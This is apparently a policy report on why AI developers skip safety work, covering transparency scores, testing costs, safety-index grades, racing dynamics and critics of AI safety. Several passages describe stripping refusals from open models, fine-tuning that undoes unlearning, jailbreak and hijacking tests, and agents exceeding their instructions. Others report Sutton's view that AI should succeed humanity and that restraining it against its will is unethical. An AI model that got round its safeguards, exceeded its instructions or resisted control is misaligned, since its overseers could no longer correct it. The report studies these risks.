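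A little evidence suggests that academics are more willing than companies to cooperate. Staufer and colleagues asked the developers of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files) to check their entries in an index. Only 23 per cent responded in any form, and four sent substantive comments. The previous year's index had a better response rate, which they attribute partly to the academic groups in it. Answering an email is much easier than running a safety programme, but the better response is what one would expect if academic developers lack money rather than interest.

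Start-ups are harder to classify. A company with eight employees and enough cash for ten months can't hire a biosecurity team, while one that has just raised $500 million can. Small companies also differ widely in what they choose to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and how they evaluate risks. The average score was about 41. AI21 Labs and Writer, two of the smaller companies, finished in the top three with IBM, well ahead of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Midjourney, also small, tied with xAI for last at 14.

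AI21 Labs raised its transparency score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, despite a substantial revision of the indicators. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. The scores are not safety grades, since many of the indicators concern matters such as data workers' conditions and energy use. But they suggest that a company's small size doesn't fully explain why it publishes nothing.

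National model projects aim to give a country its own model, often in its own language. Some are well funded. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, and the Technology Innovation Institute is part of Abu Dhabi's government, so if either skips safety work, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. They may still have trouble finding staff who have tested a large model for dangerous abilities. Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi have both published frameworks, which suggests that companies outside the United States and China can find such staff, though a project run by a small country's national library might not be able to.

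Individuals who fine-tune models are probably the largest group. A typical one might spend a weekend teaching a model to write in Icelandic or to imitate a favourite novelist, and has no colleagues, security staff or legal advice. Most of these projects need hardly any safety work. But some individuals deliberately remove a model's safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. It would be wrong to describe their makers as under-resourced, because they did extra work to remove refusals and more money for safety wouldn't have changed their minds.

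### What they leave out

The best data on missing safety work, Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 AI agents, come mostly from companies that could afford it. An agent qualified if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain industry groups or commitments, or if the agent itself attracted enough public interest. Most of the agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so many of the companies behind them are deployers rather than developers.

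Even so, 135 of the index's 240 safety fields, eight for each of 30 agents, are empty because the researchers found no public information. Twenty-five agents have no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no information about testing by outsiders. Only four have a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model underneath. This matters because an agent can delete files or send money, which a model that only answers questions cannot do.

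Staufer and colleagues read public documents and ran no tests of their own, so some fields may be empty because a company kept its tests secret. A student has less reason to hide a good test result, so a student's model that comes with no results was most likely never tested.

Model cards, the short documents that are supposed to explain what a model does, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it fails, give a better view of small developers. Zhu cites a study of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those developers most often left blank. An hour's work would fill some of these gaps, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Many developers may not know what belongs in the document, or may think that nobody will read it.

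An adapter's most dangerous omission is probably failing to check whether fine-tuning has damaged the original model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, and standard tests often missed the damage. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

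Suppose a small charity fine-tunes a model on ten years of its correspondence to answer letters from farmers. The charity checks that the letters are polite and the crop advice is correct. It has no reason to ask the model how to make a nerve agent, so it never learns that the original model would have refused and the fine-tuned one doesn't. The charity isn't opposed to safety work, but it has no budget for it. A free test that ran automatically after fine-tuning might catch the problem, if the charity knew the test existed.

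Adapters are also likely to omit security. Theft is a minor worry for most of them because anyone can download the original model, but it matters more if the adapter has added sensitive data, such as unpublished work on viruses.

### What testing costs

Whether a developer can afford dangerous-capability tests depends on how their cost compares with the rest of its budget. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train", as Epoch AI quotes him. Epoch estimates that the training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the bill was $30 million, then 10²³ FLOP cost about $83,000:

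$30,000,000 ÷ 360 ≈ $83,000

Epoch calls a model "large-scale" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, so $83,000 is a fair guess at the cost of training a small but serious model. A university might pay more than Anthropic for the same computing, and prices have probably changed since 2024.

Test prices are harder to find, so the ones here are assumptions. Suppose a basic set of tests costs $250,000, with $100,000 for two specialists for three months, $100,000 for outside experts in biology and hacking, and $50,000 for computing. A reduced version that relies on borrowed tools and a few days of expert help might cost $50,000, and a set of automated questions with no experts might cost $2,000. The last column of the table assumes a fine-tuning job that costs $1,000.

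| Testing | Share of a $30 million training run | Share of an $83,000 training run | Share of a $1,000 fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set, $250,000 | 0.8% | 300% | 25,000% |
| Reduced set, $50,000 | 0.2% | 60% | 5,000% |
| Automatic questions, $2,000 | 0.007% | 2.4% | 200% |

The conclusion would hold even if the assumed prices were five times too high or too low. The basic set would still cost at most about 4 per cent of the large training budget and at least 60 per cent of the small one. Testing takes a larger share of the small budget mainly because of expert time. A biologist needs about as long to judge a dangerous answer from a cheap model as from an expensive one, so testing costs don't fall in proportion to training costs.

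Not every small developer needs to spend $250,000 on testing. The automatic questions can be a first filter. If a model scores far below older models that have been public for years without trouble, the expensive tests are probably a waste of money. The developer should pay for them only if the model does surprisingly well or was trained on unusually sensitive data.

Adapters can also rely on tests that others have already run. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available. One company's test can spare thousands of adapters from repeating it. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests,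 so adapters of those models had less to rely on.

Writing a policy is much cheaper than testing. METR offers a draft framework for developers below the frontier, which a small team could adapt in a few days. But the framework is of little use if the team can't pay for the tests it promises to run, and the team would still need someone who can interpret a worrying result.

### Does low capability make this group harmless?

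One could argue that this lack of means matters little, because developers with little money build weak models, and a weak model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe. If so, the tests they didn't run would have found nothing, and the money to fund them would do more good almost anywhere else.

This argument is reasonable for developers who train from scratch, since an $83,000 training run won't produce anything like the best models of the same year. But even here the protection is weakening, because small teams are getting better results from fewer resources. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The result covers only those tests, and few non-profits have the institute's budget, but it shows that a modest model can sometimes do well.

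The argument is much weaker for adapters, who make up most of the group. An adapter's model is about as capable as the one it started from, and the best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the frontier. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first able to guide an amateur through a serious attack on a power grid. If the lag is six months, an open-weight model can do the same in July. The charity that answers farmers' letters could be running a version of it in August on the same budget as before, so its lack of money would have protected the public for about seven months.

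A few months' protection is still useful if people use the time to prepare. Companies can use a new frontier model to find and repair holes in their own software before an open-weight model with the same skill appears, which makes the skill less dangerous by then. The delay helps less with biological threats, since nobody can design, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in half a year.

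Adapters differ in how much danger they add. An attacker who can download the original model does not need the charity's version, particularly if the original's safeguards are easy to remove. In that case, the decision that mattered was the original developer's, to release the weights. An adapter adds more danger if it gives the model a new ability, connects it to real equipment, or damages a safeguard that would have been hard to remove.

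Few current safeguards are that hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to hold up better, but only the original developer can do that. Safety funding may therefore achieve more at the 10 to 20 companies that train the models than among the thousands of people who adapt them.

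The size of the group is the best remaining reason for concern. Suppose that 20,000 adapters each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster through an honest mistake. Together they would have about a 2 per cent chance per year, which is far too high, even if none of them did anything that looked reckless. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the true chance is surely much lower for someone who teaches a model Icelandic. Thousands of adapters also start from the same few models and would share the same hidden flaw, so the risks are not independent and many failures could occur in the same year. But for the same reason, fixing one popular model before its release could protect the projects of thousands of developers who will never run a safety test.

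## Why do developers with ample means neglect safety?

Several companies that train highly capable models could easily pay for standard safety work but skip much of it. The broadest evidence comes from the AI Safety Index, published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for hacking ability and whether employees can safely report problems. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas.

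| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
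| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

xAI failed narrowly, since a D minus starts at 0.7. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a bad test result to the decision to release a model. They also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children on a large scale. DeepSeek failed because it had no safety framework, no clear governance structure and little to show on testing for severe risks. Mistral had no published framework either, did badly on safety benchmarks, and has leaders who play down the risks of frontier AI.

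### How far to trust the grades

The index relies mostly on what companies choose to publish. Ten of the 37 indicators measure information sharing directly, and the institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

The failing grades probably reflect more than secrecy, although the overall scores may be too low for Chinese companies. Without the information-sharing grade, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral still have the lowest averages, in the same order. The grade for current harms depends less on company documents because it includes outsiders' tests of the models and reports of real incidents. xAI and Mistral still fail there, but DeepSeek ties with Meta, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than both.

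The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within an area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given every company higher grades. It's less clear that it would have ranked them differently, though reviewers who worry about catastrophe may favor companies that talk about it.

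Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose business customers can add the safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. No company can prevent this after releasing the weights. But a company with open models can still test them and publish a framework. Z.ai also releases its weights, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

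### What the richest companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored the twelve published safety frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. It took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Amazon and Microsoft got 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

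The standard is deliberately demanding and the industry is young, so low scores are unsurprising, but lack of money can't explain them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, and none scored more than 20 per cent for a document that costs very little to write.

These scores measure whether a company has promised a process in writing, not whether it keeps the promise or whether the process would work. This partly explains why Meta scored just above Google DeepMind here but well below it in the AI Safety Index, which also counts research and testing.

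### xAI

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, can certainly afford safety tests. If computing cost it about as much as it cost Anthropic, training its Grok-3 model took over $80 million, so a $250,000 set of dangerous-capability tests would have added about 0.3 per cent to the bill.

xAI does publish some safety material. It has a framework, some results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and some of the standing instructions (system prompts) that it gives its models. It doesn't publish a description of how its models should behave, which OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the reviewers found no data on whether its models can carry out AI research.

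xAI appears to understand the dangers of AI fairly well but to commit itself to very little in response. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives its framework 31 per cent for modelling how AI could cause harm, the second-best result of the twelve after Meta. For treating those risks, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring, it gets 5 per cent, the lowest of the twelve.

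xAI's record in 2025 gives the same impression. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. An early draft of its safety framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August, left them out. Grok 4's hacking ability already exceeded the draft's limits. xAI published a fuller framework before the summer of 2026, but it still named nobody with the authority to stop a release. The company fell from fourth to seventh in the AI Safety Index.

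xAI has offered little in its own defence, and it didn't answer the institute's survey. The best evidence in its favour is that Musk personally supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. But the reviewers saw a gap between Musk's statements and the company's conduct, and the company itself has been largely silent on policy.

xAI's record looks more like negligence than principled opposition to safety. A company that thought safety tests were pointless would have little reason to publish scenarios of catastrophe or promise to share test results. But negligence might not describe everything xAI does, since it also wants to supply AI to the military "without ideological constraints", which sounds more like a principle.

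### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's means are harder to judge. It is a private company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It had no model among the top ten in April 2026, but the institute kept it in the index because of its sustained investment in very advanced AI. A company that can train models near the frontier can presumably pay for a few specialists in biology and hacking.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and papers explaining how it built them, but it has published no safety framework, governance structure or whistleblower policy. It also never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit. Its grade from the institute fell from D to F in half a year. The edition that gave the F may understate both its abilities and its safety work, because DeepSeek released its V4 model after the institute had chosen which companies to include.

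DeepSeek hasn't publicly responded to the index's criticism, so any defence has to be inferred from its circumstances. The most plausible is that Chinese companies are subject to state rules and voluntary policies are an American custom. This has some merit, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud work under the same rules, haven't published a framework either, and still scored nearly twice as high. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

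DeepSeek can therefore reasonably be called negligent, though with less certainty than xAI. DeepSeek's managers might lack people who know how to test for severe risks, or they might have considered the tests and rejected them. An offer of free testing from a Chinese institute would help settle the question.

### The GLM-5.2 test

A developer's secrecy about its safety work can't explain a bad result when outsiders test the model themselves. SaferAI gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

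CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the model had some safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser, with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

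These results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks didn't mention a bad purpose either. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests when users state a criminal purpose, but real criminals have no reason to state one.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add to its online service, and compared it with American models that had all their filters on. The comparison is still fair because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way.

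Refusals can also hinder defenders, because repairing a security hole often requires asking the same questions as exploiting it. When an attacker struck Hugging Face in July 2026, its defenders turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

Z.ai took more care with its next model. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners took part in the testing (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models that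 are best at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

So Z.ai cares somewhat about safety. It accepted a two-week delay, but not the much larger sacrifice of giving up an open release.

### Racing

A company may skip tests because it fears that a competitor will release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this fear with simple mathematics. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe, so if the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 per cent chance of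 a disaster that hurts everyone.

Suppose company A is ahead of company B by 0.2 in ability. Each company values its own safe win at 1, the other's safe win at 0.5, and a disaster at 0.

If A chooses full safety, B can win by choosing anything below 0.8. B will want to, because an almost 80 per cent chance of a safe win is worth nearly 0.8 to it, while a safe win by A is worth only 0.5. A then has to cut its own safety a little to stay ahead, B cuts again, and so on. They stop when overtaking is no longer worth it for B. If A's safety level is s, B has to go down to s − 0.2 to overtake, so B gives up when

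s − 0.2 = 0.5 × s

This gives s = 0.4. A wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Both companies would have been better off if A had won with full safety, but neither could bring that about alone.

In general, the winner's safety level is A's lead divided by what each company loses when the other wins safely, capped at 1.

| A's lead | Value of a safe win by the other company | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
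|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20% |

A smaller lead or greater hostility between the companies makes the race more dangerous. If this model of the race is roughly right, the narrowing gap AISI measured between open and closed models on hacking is bad for safety as well as security. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know each other's abilities, and AI companies know them quite well from public test results.

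There is some direct evidence that companies think this way. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several of them measure risk relative to their competitors, so a danger counts for less if a competitor has already created it.

But the model assumes a single winner, whereas real companies sell rival AI systems at the same time, and some customers will pay more for one they trust. It also explains the neglect of burdensome precautions better than the neglect of easy ones. Racing could be why a company skips three months of expert testing, but it hardly explains a missing whistleblower policy, which a lawyer can write in a few days without delaying a release.

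### Costs that fall on others

Even a company with no competitors could profit from neglect if other people would bear most of the damage. Suppose that testing a model properly would delay its release by three months and cost the company $200 million in profit. Suppose also that the tests would remove a 1 per cent chance of the model helping attackers to do $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the tests are well worth it for society. But if the company expected to pay for only 2 per cent of any damage, its own share would be $10 million, and skipping the tests would leave it $190 million better off. (These numbers are invented.)

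Open weights probably make this worse, because the victim of an attack may never find out which model the attacker used. Mistral's reply to the index has the same weakness, because the controls a business adds to an open model to protect itself don't protect a hospital that was never a customer from an attacker using the same model.

The results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. CAISI also tested it for hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent against its own user. None of the publicly available attacks worked, and GLM-5.2 resisted new ones for longer than other open-weight models did. Z.ai did much better at preventing hijacking, which hurts its customers, than at preventing the model from helping people build attacks, which mostly hurts strangers. One model is weak evidence, and the better resistance to hijacking could have come from general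 improvements in training.

Penalties don't yet add much to the cost of neglecting safety. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, which is little more than 1 per cent of what it roughly cost to train Grok-3. It also isn't clear what would count as a violation.

### Waiting for the regulator

A company may also assume that safety means complying with the law. China's legal requirements are extensive. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must file its algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment. It must also label AI-generated content and record where its training data came from. The Future of Life Institute notes that fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and that officials can suspend a service or revoke a licence. Technical standards are officially voluntary,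 but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

Checking whether a company has published a safety policy, the usual Western test, is therefore misleading in China. An American company that publishes nothing has probably promised nothing, but a Chinese company that does the same may still have to satisfy an inspector who can shut it down. That is a stronger reason for care than most voluntary promises.

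However, one reviewer called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity", and the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. The authorities have signalled that they plan standards for this. Until those exist, DeepSeek could obey every national rule without checking whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

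Elsewhere, too, a demanding regulator doesn't guarantee that a developer will be careful. Mistral ranked last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

### Nobody with the power to stop a release

Competition and low liability give managers reasons to release early, and in most companies apparently nobody inside can overrule them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed whether twelve frameworks provided for an executive whose main job is managing risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, three other companies mentioned something similar, and the median score for this criterion was zero. Seven of the frameworks gave no role to internal auditors, who in a bank or an airline would check whether managers follow their own rules.

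The AI Safety Index found the same weakness even among the better companies. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can override it. Google DeepMind doesn't make clear who could halt a launch without top executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. xAI has no body with even an advisory role.

A chief executive with full control could cancel a launch faster than any committee and isn't necessarily careless, but the same person usually also answers for revenue and release dates. So a test result that arrives a week before a launch goes to the person with the most to lose from acting on it. Without a clear rule about who decides, the result may not reach anyone in time.

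This could explain why a company pays for tests and then ignores the results, which simple greed doesn't explain. The problem would also be fairly cheap to fix. The company would need to pay one salary for an independent risk officer and accept that the officer will stop some launches.

### The careful companies neglect things too

The leading companies also neglect safety, but to a lesser degree than xAI and DeepSeek. None of the nine companies in the index had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much AI improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

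The most important retreat is from promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in some form to stop if a model came close to a dangerous threshold before the safeguards were ready, and all four have weakened that promise. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One of the reviewers said this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own.

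In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

The companies reason, plausibly, that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The example with A and B helps to show when this is right. Suppose A promises a safety level of 0.9 whatever happens. B can now win with any level below 0.7, and it will choose one just below that because it has no reason to take more risk than it needs to. The chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to about 30 per cent, even though A loses the race. But A's payoff drops slightly, from 0.4 to about 0.35, so A has a selfish reason not to make the promise.

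The result reverses if B would choose a safety level of 0 no matter what A did. If A keeps its promise, B wins and disaster is certain. If A cuts its safety level to just under 0.2, it stays ahead and the chance of disaster falls to about 80 per cent.

Whether a company should pause alone depends partly on why its competitors are careless. A competitor that skips tests only because it is racing will probably test more once the pressure eases. One that never thinks about testing, or believes testing is wrong, will carry on as before.

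## Who rejects AI safety on principle, and do they build advanced models?

Many prominent people in technology argue against some or all AI safety work, but very few of them control a powerful model. Among developers near the frontier, Mistral comes closest to rejecting AI safety on principle, though that description only partly fits.

Critics of AI safety hold at least five positions, which people often confuse with one another. Some think catastrophic risk is unreal or far off. Others fear regulation more than the risk, regard faster progress as a moral duty, want AI to take humanity's place, or see a model's refusals as censorship.

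People who agree on one of these can disagree on another. Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun both warn against heavy regulation, but they differ on how soon human-level AI might arrive. Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, has put the chance of something like human-level AI by 2040 at one in two, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it may not arrive in his lifetime, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026).

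### Catastrophic risk is unreal or far off

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has made this case several times. In February 2026 he said that extreme risks "are still science fiction" and dismissed warnings about them as mostly a distraction, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* in Le Monde. He thinks the real danger in the near term is AI's influence on how people think and vote. He added that the people who warn about extreme risks are the ones who control the tools that could have this influence.

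In October he made the more technical argument that AI is still software running on physical machines and that its operators can disconnect it, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). He attributed recent cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions to poor design and supervision, and said they didn't show that AI can act independently of its developers.

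LeCun says that current AI systems cannot really reason because they lack "world models", or internal pictures of how the world works. Ta Nea reports that he sees these systems as amplifiers of human intelligence and has called claims of existential risk complete nonsense.

Mensch's point about disconnecting AI is sound when one company runs the model. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Washington that a rogue model had been "deactivated permanently". But thezvi also points out that open-weight models cannot have a kill switch, because copies run on other people's machines. Mensch's own company, Mistral, publishes weights, so he could not switch off every copy of its open models.

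If agents misbehaved in the recent incidents because of bad design and supervision, as he says, developers should test for those faults before release.

Doubting that AI will wipe out humanity is very different from refusing to test a model. Take the basic set of tests from earlier, with an assumed price of $250,000, and an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The tests are worth their cost if the chance that they prevent the attack is more than 1 in 200,000:

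$250,000 ÷ $50,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 200,000

Given these numbers, a sceptic would have to be almost certain of being right to justify rejecting the tests. The tests would also be worth running even if LeCun is right about world models, because an attack on a country's hospitals or power grid doesn't require superintelligence.

### Regulation is worse than the risk

Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, published the best-known statement of several of these views, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner can never gather enough information to run an economy well, because that information is spread among the people closest to each buyer. As an example of the harm caution can do, Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is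 safe, for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. He calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, who writes as Beff Jezos, argues against regulation in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The essay draws on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more within it. It argues that regulation makes companies more alike, so society adapts more slowly. It also argues that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, and that their mistakes spread to everyone they regulate.

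Sutton's *The future of AI* compares the politics of AI to the politics of people, and argues that in both, people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. LeCun and Mensch worry, more practically, that talk of extreme risks helps large companies to limit competition. The worry is reasonable, because a company with thousands of employees can afford compliance work that would put a start-up out of business.

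Trial and error works well when the people who make a mistake bear the consequences. If ten airlines try ten booking systems, the airline with the worst one loses customers and the others learn from it. If ten developers try ten levels of caution with models that could help make a pathogen, the least cautious one could harm the customers of all the others. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only describes how a population improves if it survives.

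thezvi has a sharper reply about open-weight models. Members of the US Congress recently introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers safety frameworks and incident reports. He writes that some critics would accept only a law that always lets anyone publish any open model, and that no such law could also deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. This is convincing against people who want both. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can simply give up the second aim, so much of the argument about regulation comes back to how likely a catastrophe is.

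Opposing a law gives a developer no reason to skip voluntary tests. If anything, a developer that wants to avoid government oversight has more reason to run them, to show that it can manage safety without that oversight.

### Faster progress is a moral duty

Andreessen argues that almost everything good comes from growth, and that technology is the only permanent source of growth. He says AI could prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, so more people will die if it is slowed down. He calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value, while the rest goes to society.

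This position leads most directly to rejecting safety work. Andreessen describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and says its names have included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) calls him an iconic thinker but says he "jumps the shark" near the end of the essay, where he lists his enemies. His firm has not dropped the essay, though. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their 2023 conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

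The e/acc version rests on physics. According to beff, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy and turn it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence because it moves resources to where they are useful. beff concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

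The last step doesn't follow from the others. Even if physics favoured a particular future, people would still have to decide whether they wanted it. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a living forest does, but that isn't a reason to start one. In reply to the essay, one reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body for younger living things.

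Andreessen's argument about lives is much better, because delay really can kill people. But as a columnist asked in Fortune (2023), what about the lives that AI could end? Suppose that AI medicine would save a million lives a year. A three-month delay would then cost 250,000 lives. If the same delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by 0.25 percentage points, it would save as many lives as it cost. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, about 0.003 percentage points would be enough. (The lives saved by medicine are invented.)

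Whether there is a duty to go faster depends on the size of the risk, which Andreessen doesn't estimate. He says only that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be. A few weeks of testing would also delay medical benefits very little, since doctors could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Nordhaus estimated that most of a technology's benefits go to people other than its creators, and most of its damage may fall on them too.

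### AI should succeed humanity

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and reward. He set out his view in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, as an argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no agreed view of how to run the world, and no government or organisation that could impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
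3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented, is inevitable. Patel accepted all of this prediction. Sutton also argues that people should welcome the succession. He describes four great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He says people will understand the intelligence they design, whereas they can make children without understanding how intelligence works. They can choose to see these AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He also thinks humanity's record is fairly poor, which makes him more open to change.

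The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton has also argued it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. A developer who agreed might object to some safety work even if it were free, particularly tools for restraining a system against its will.

Patel replied that the kind of successor matters. He said a Russian in the 1900s might have wanted change without wanting the Bolshevik revolution, and people would worry about a future generation of Nazis even though they were human. He suggested giving AI sound values, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that any values are universal, but he agreed that people should try to make the future good, that change should be voluntary, and that some successions could turn out badly.

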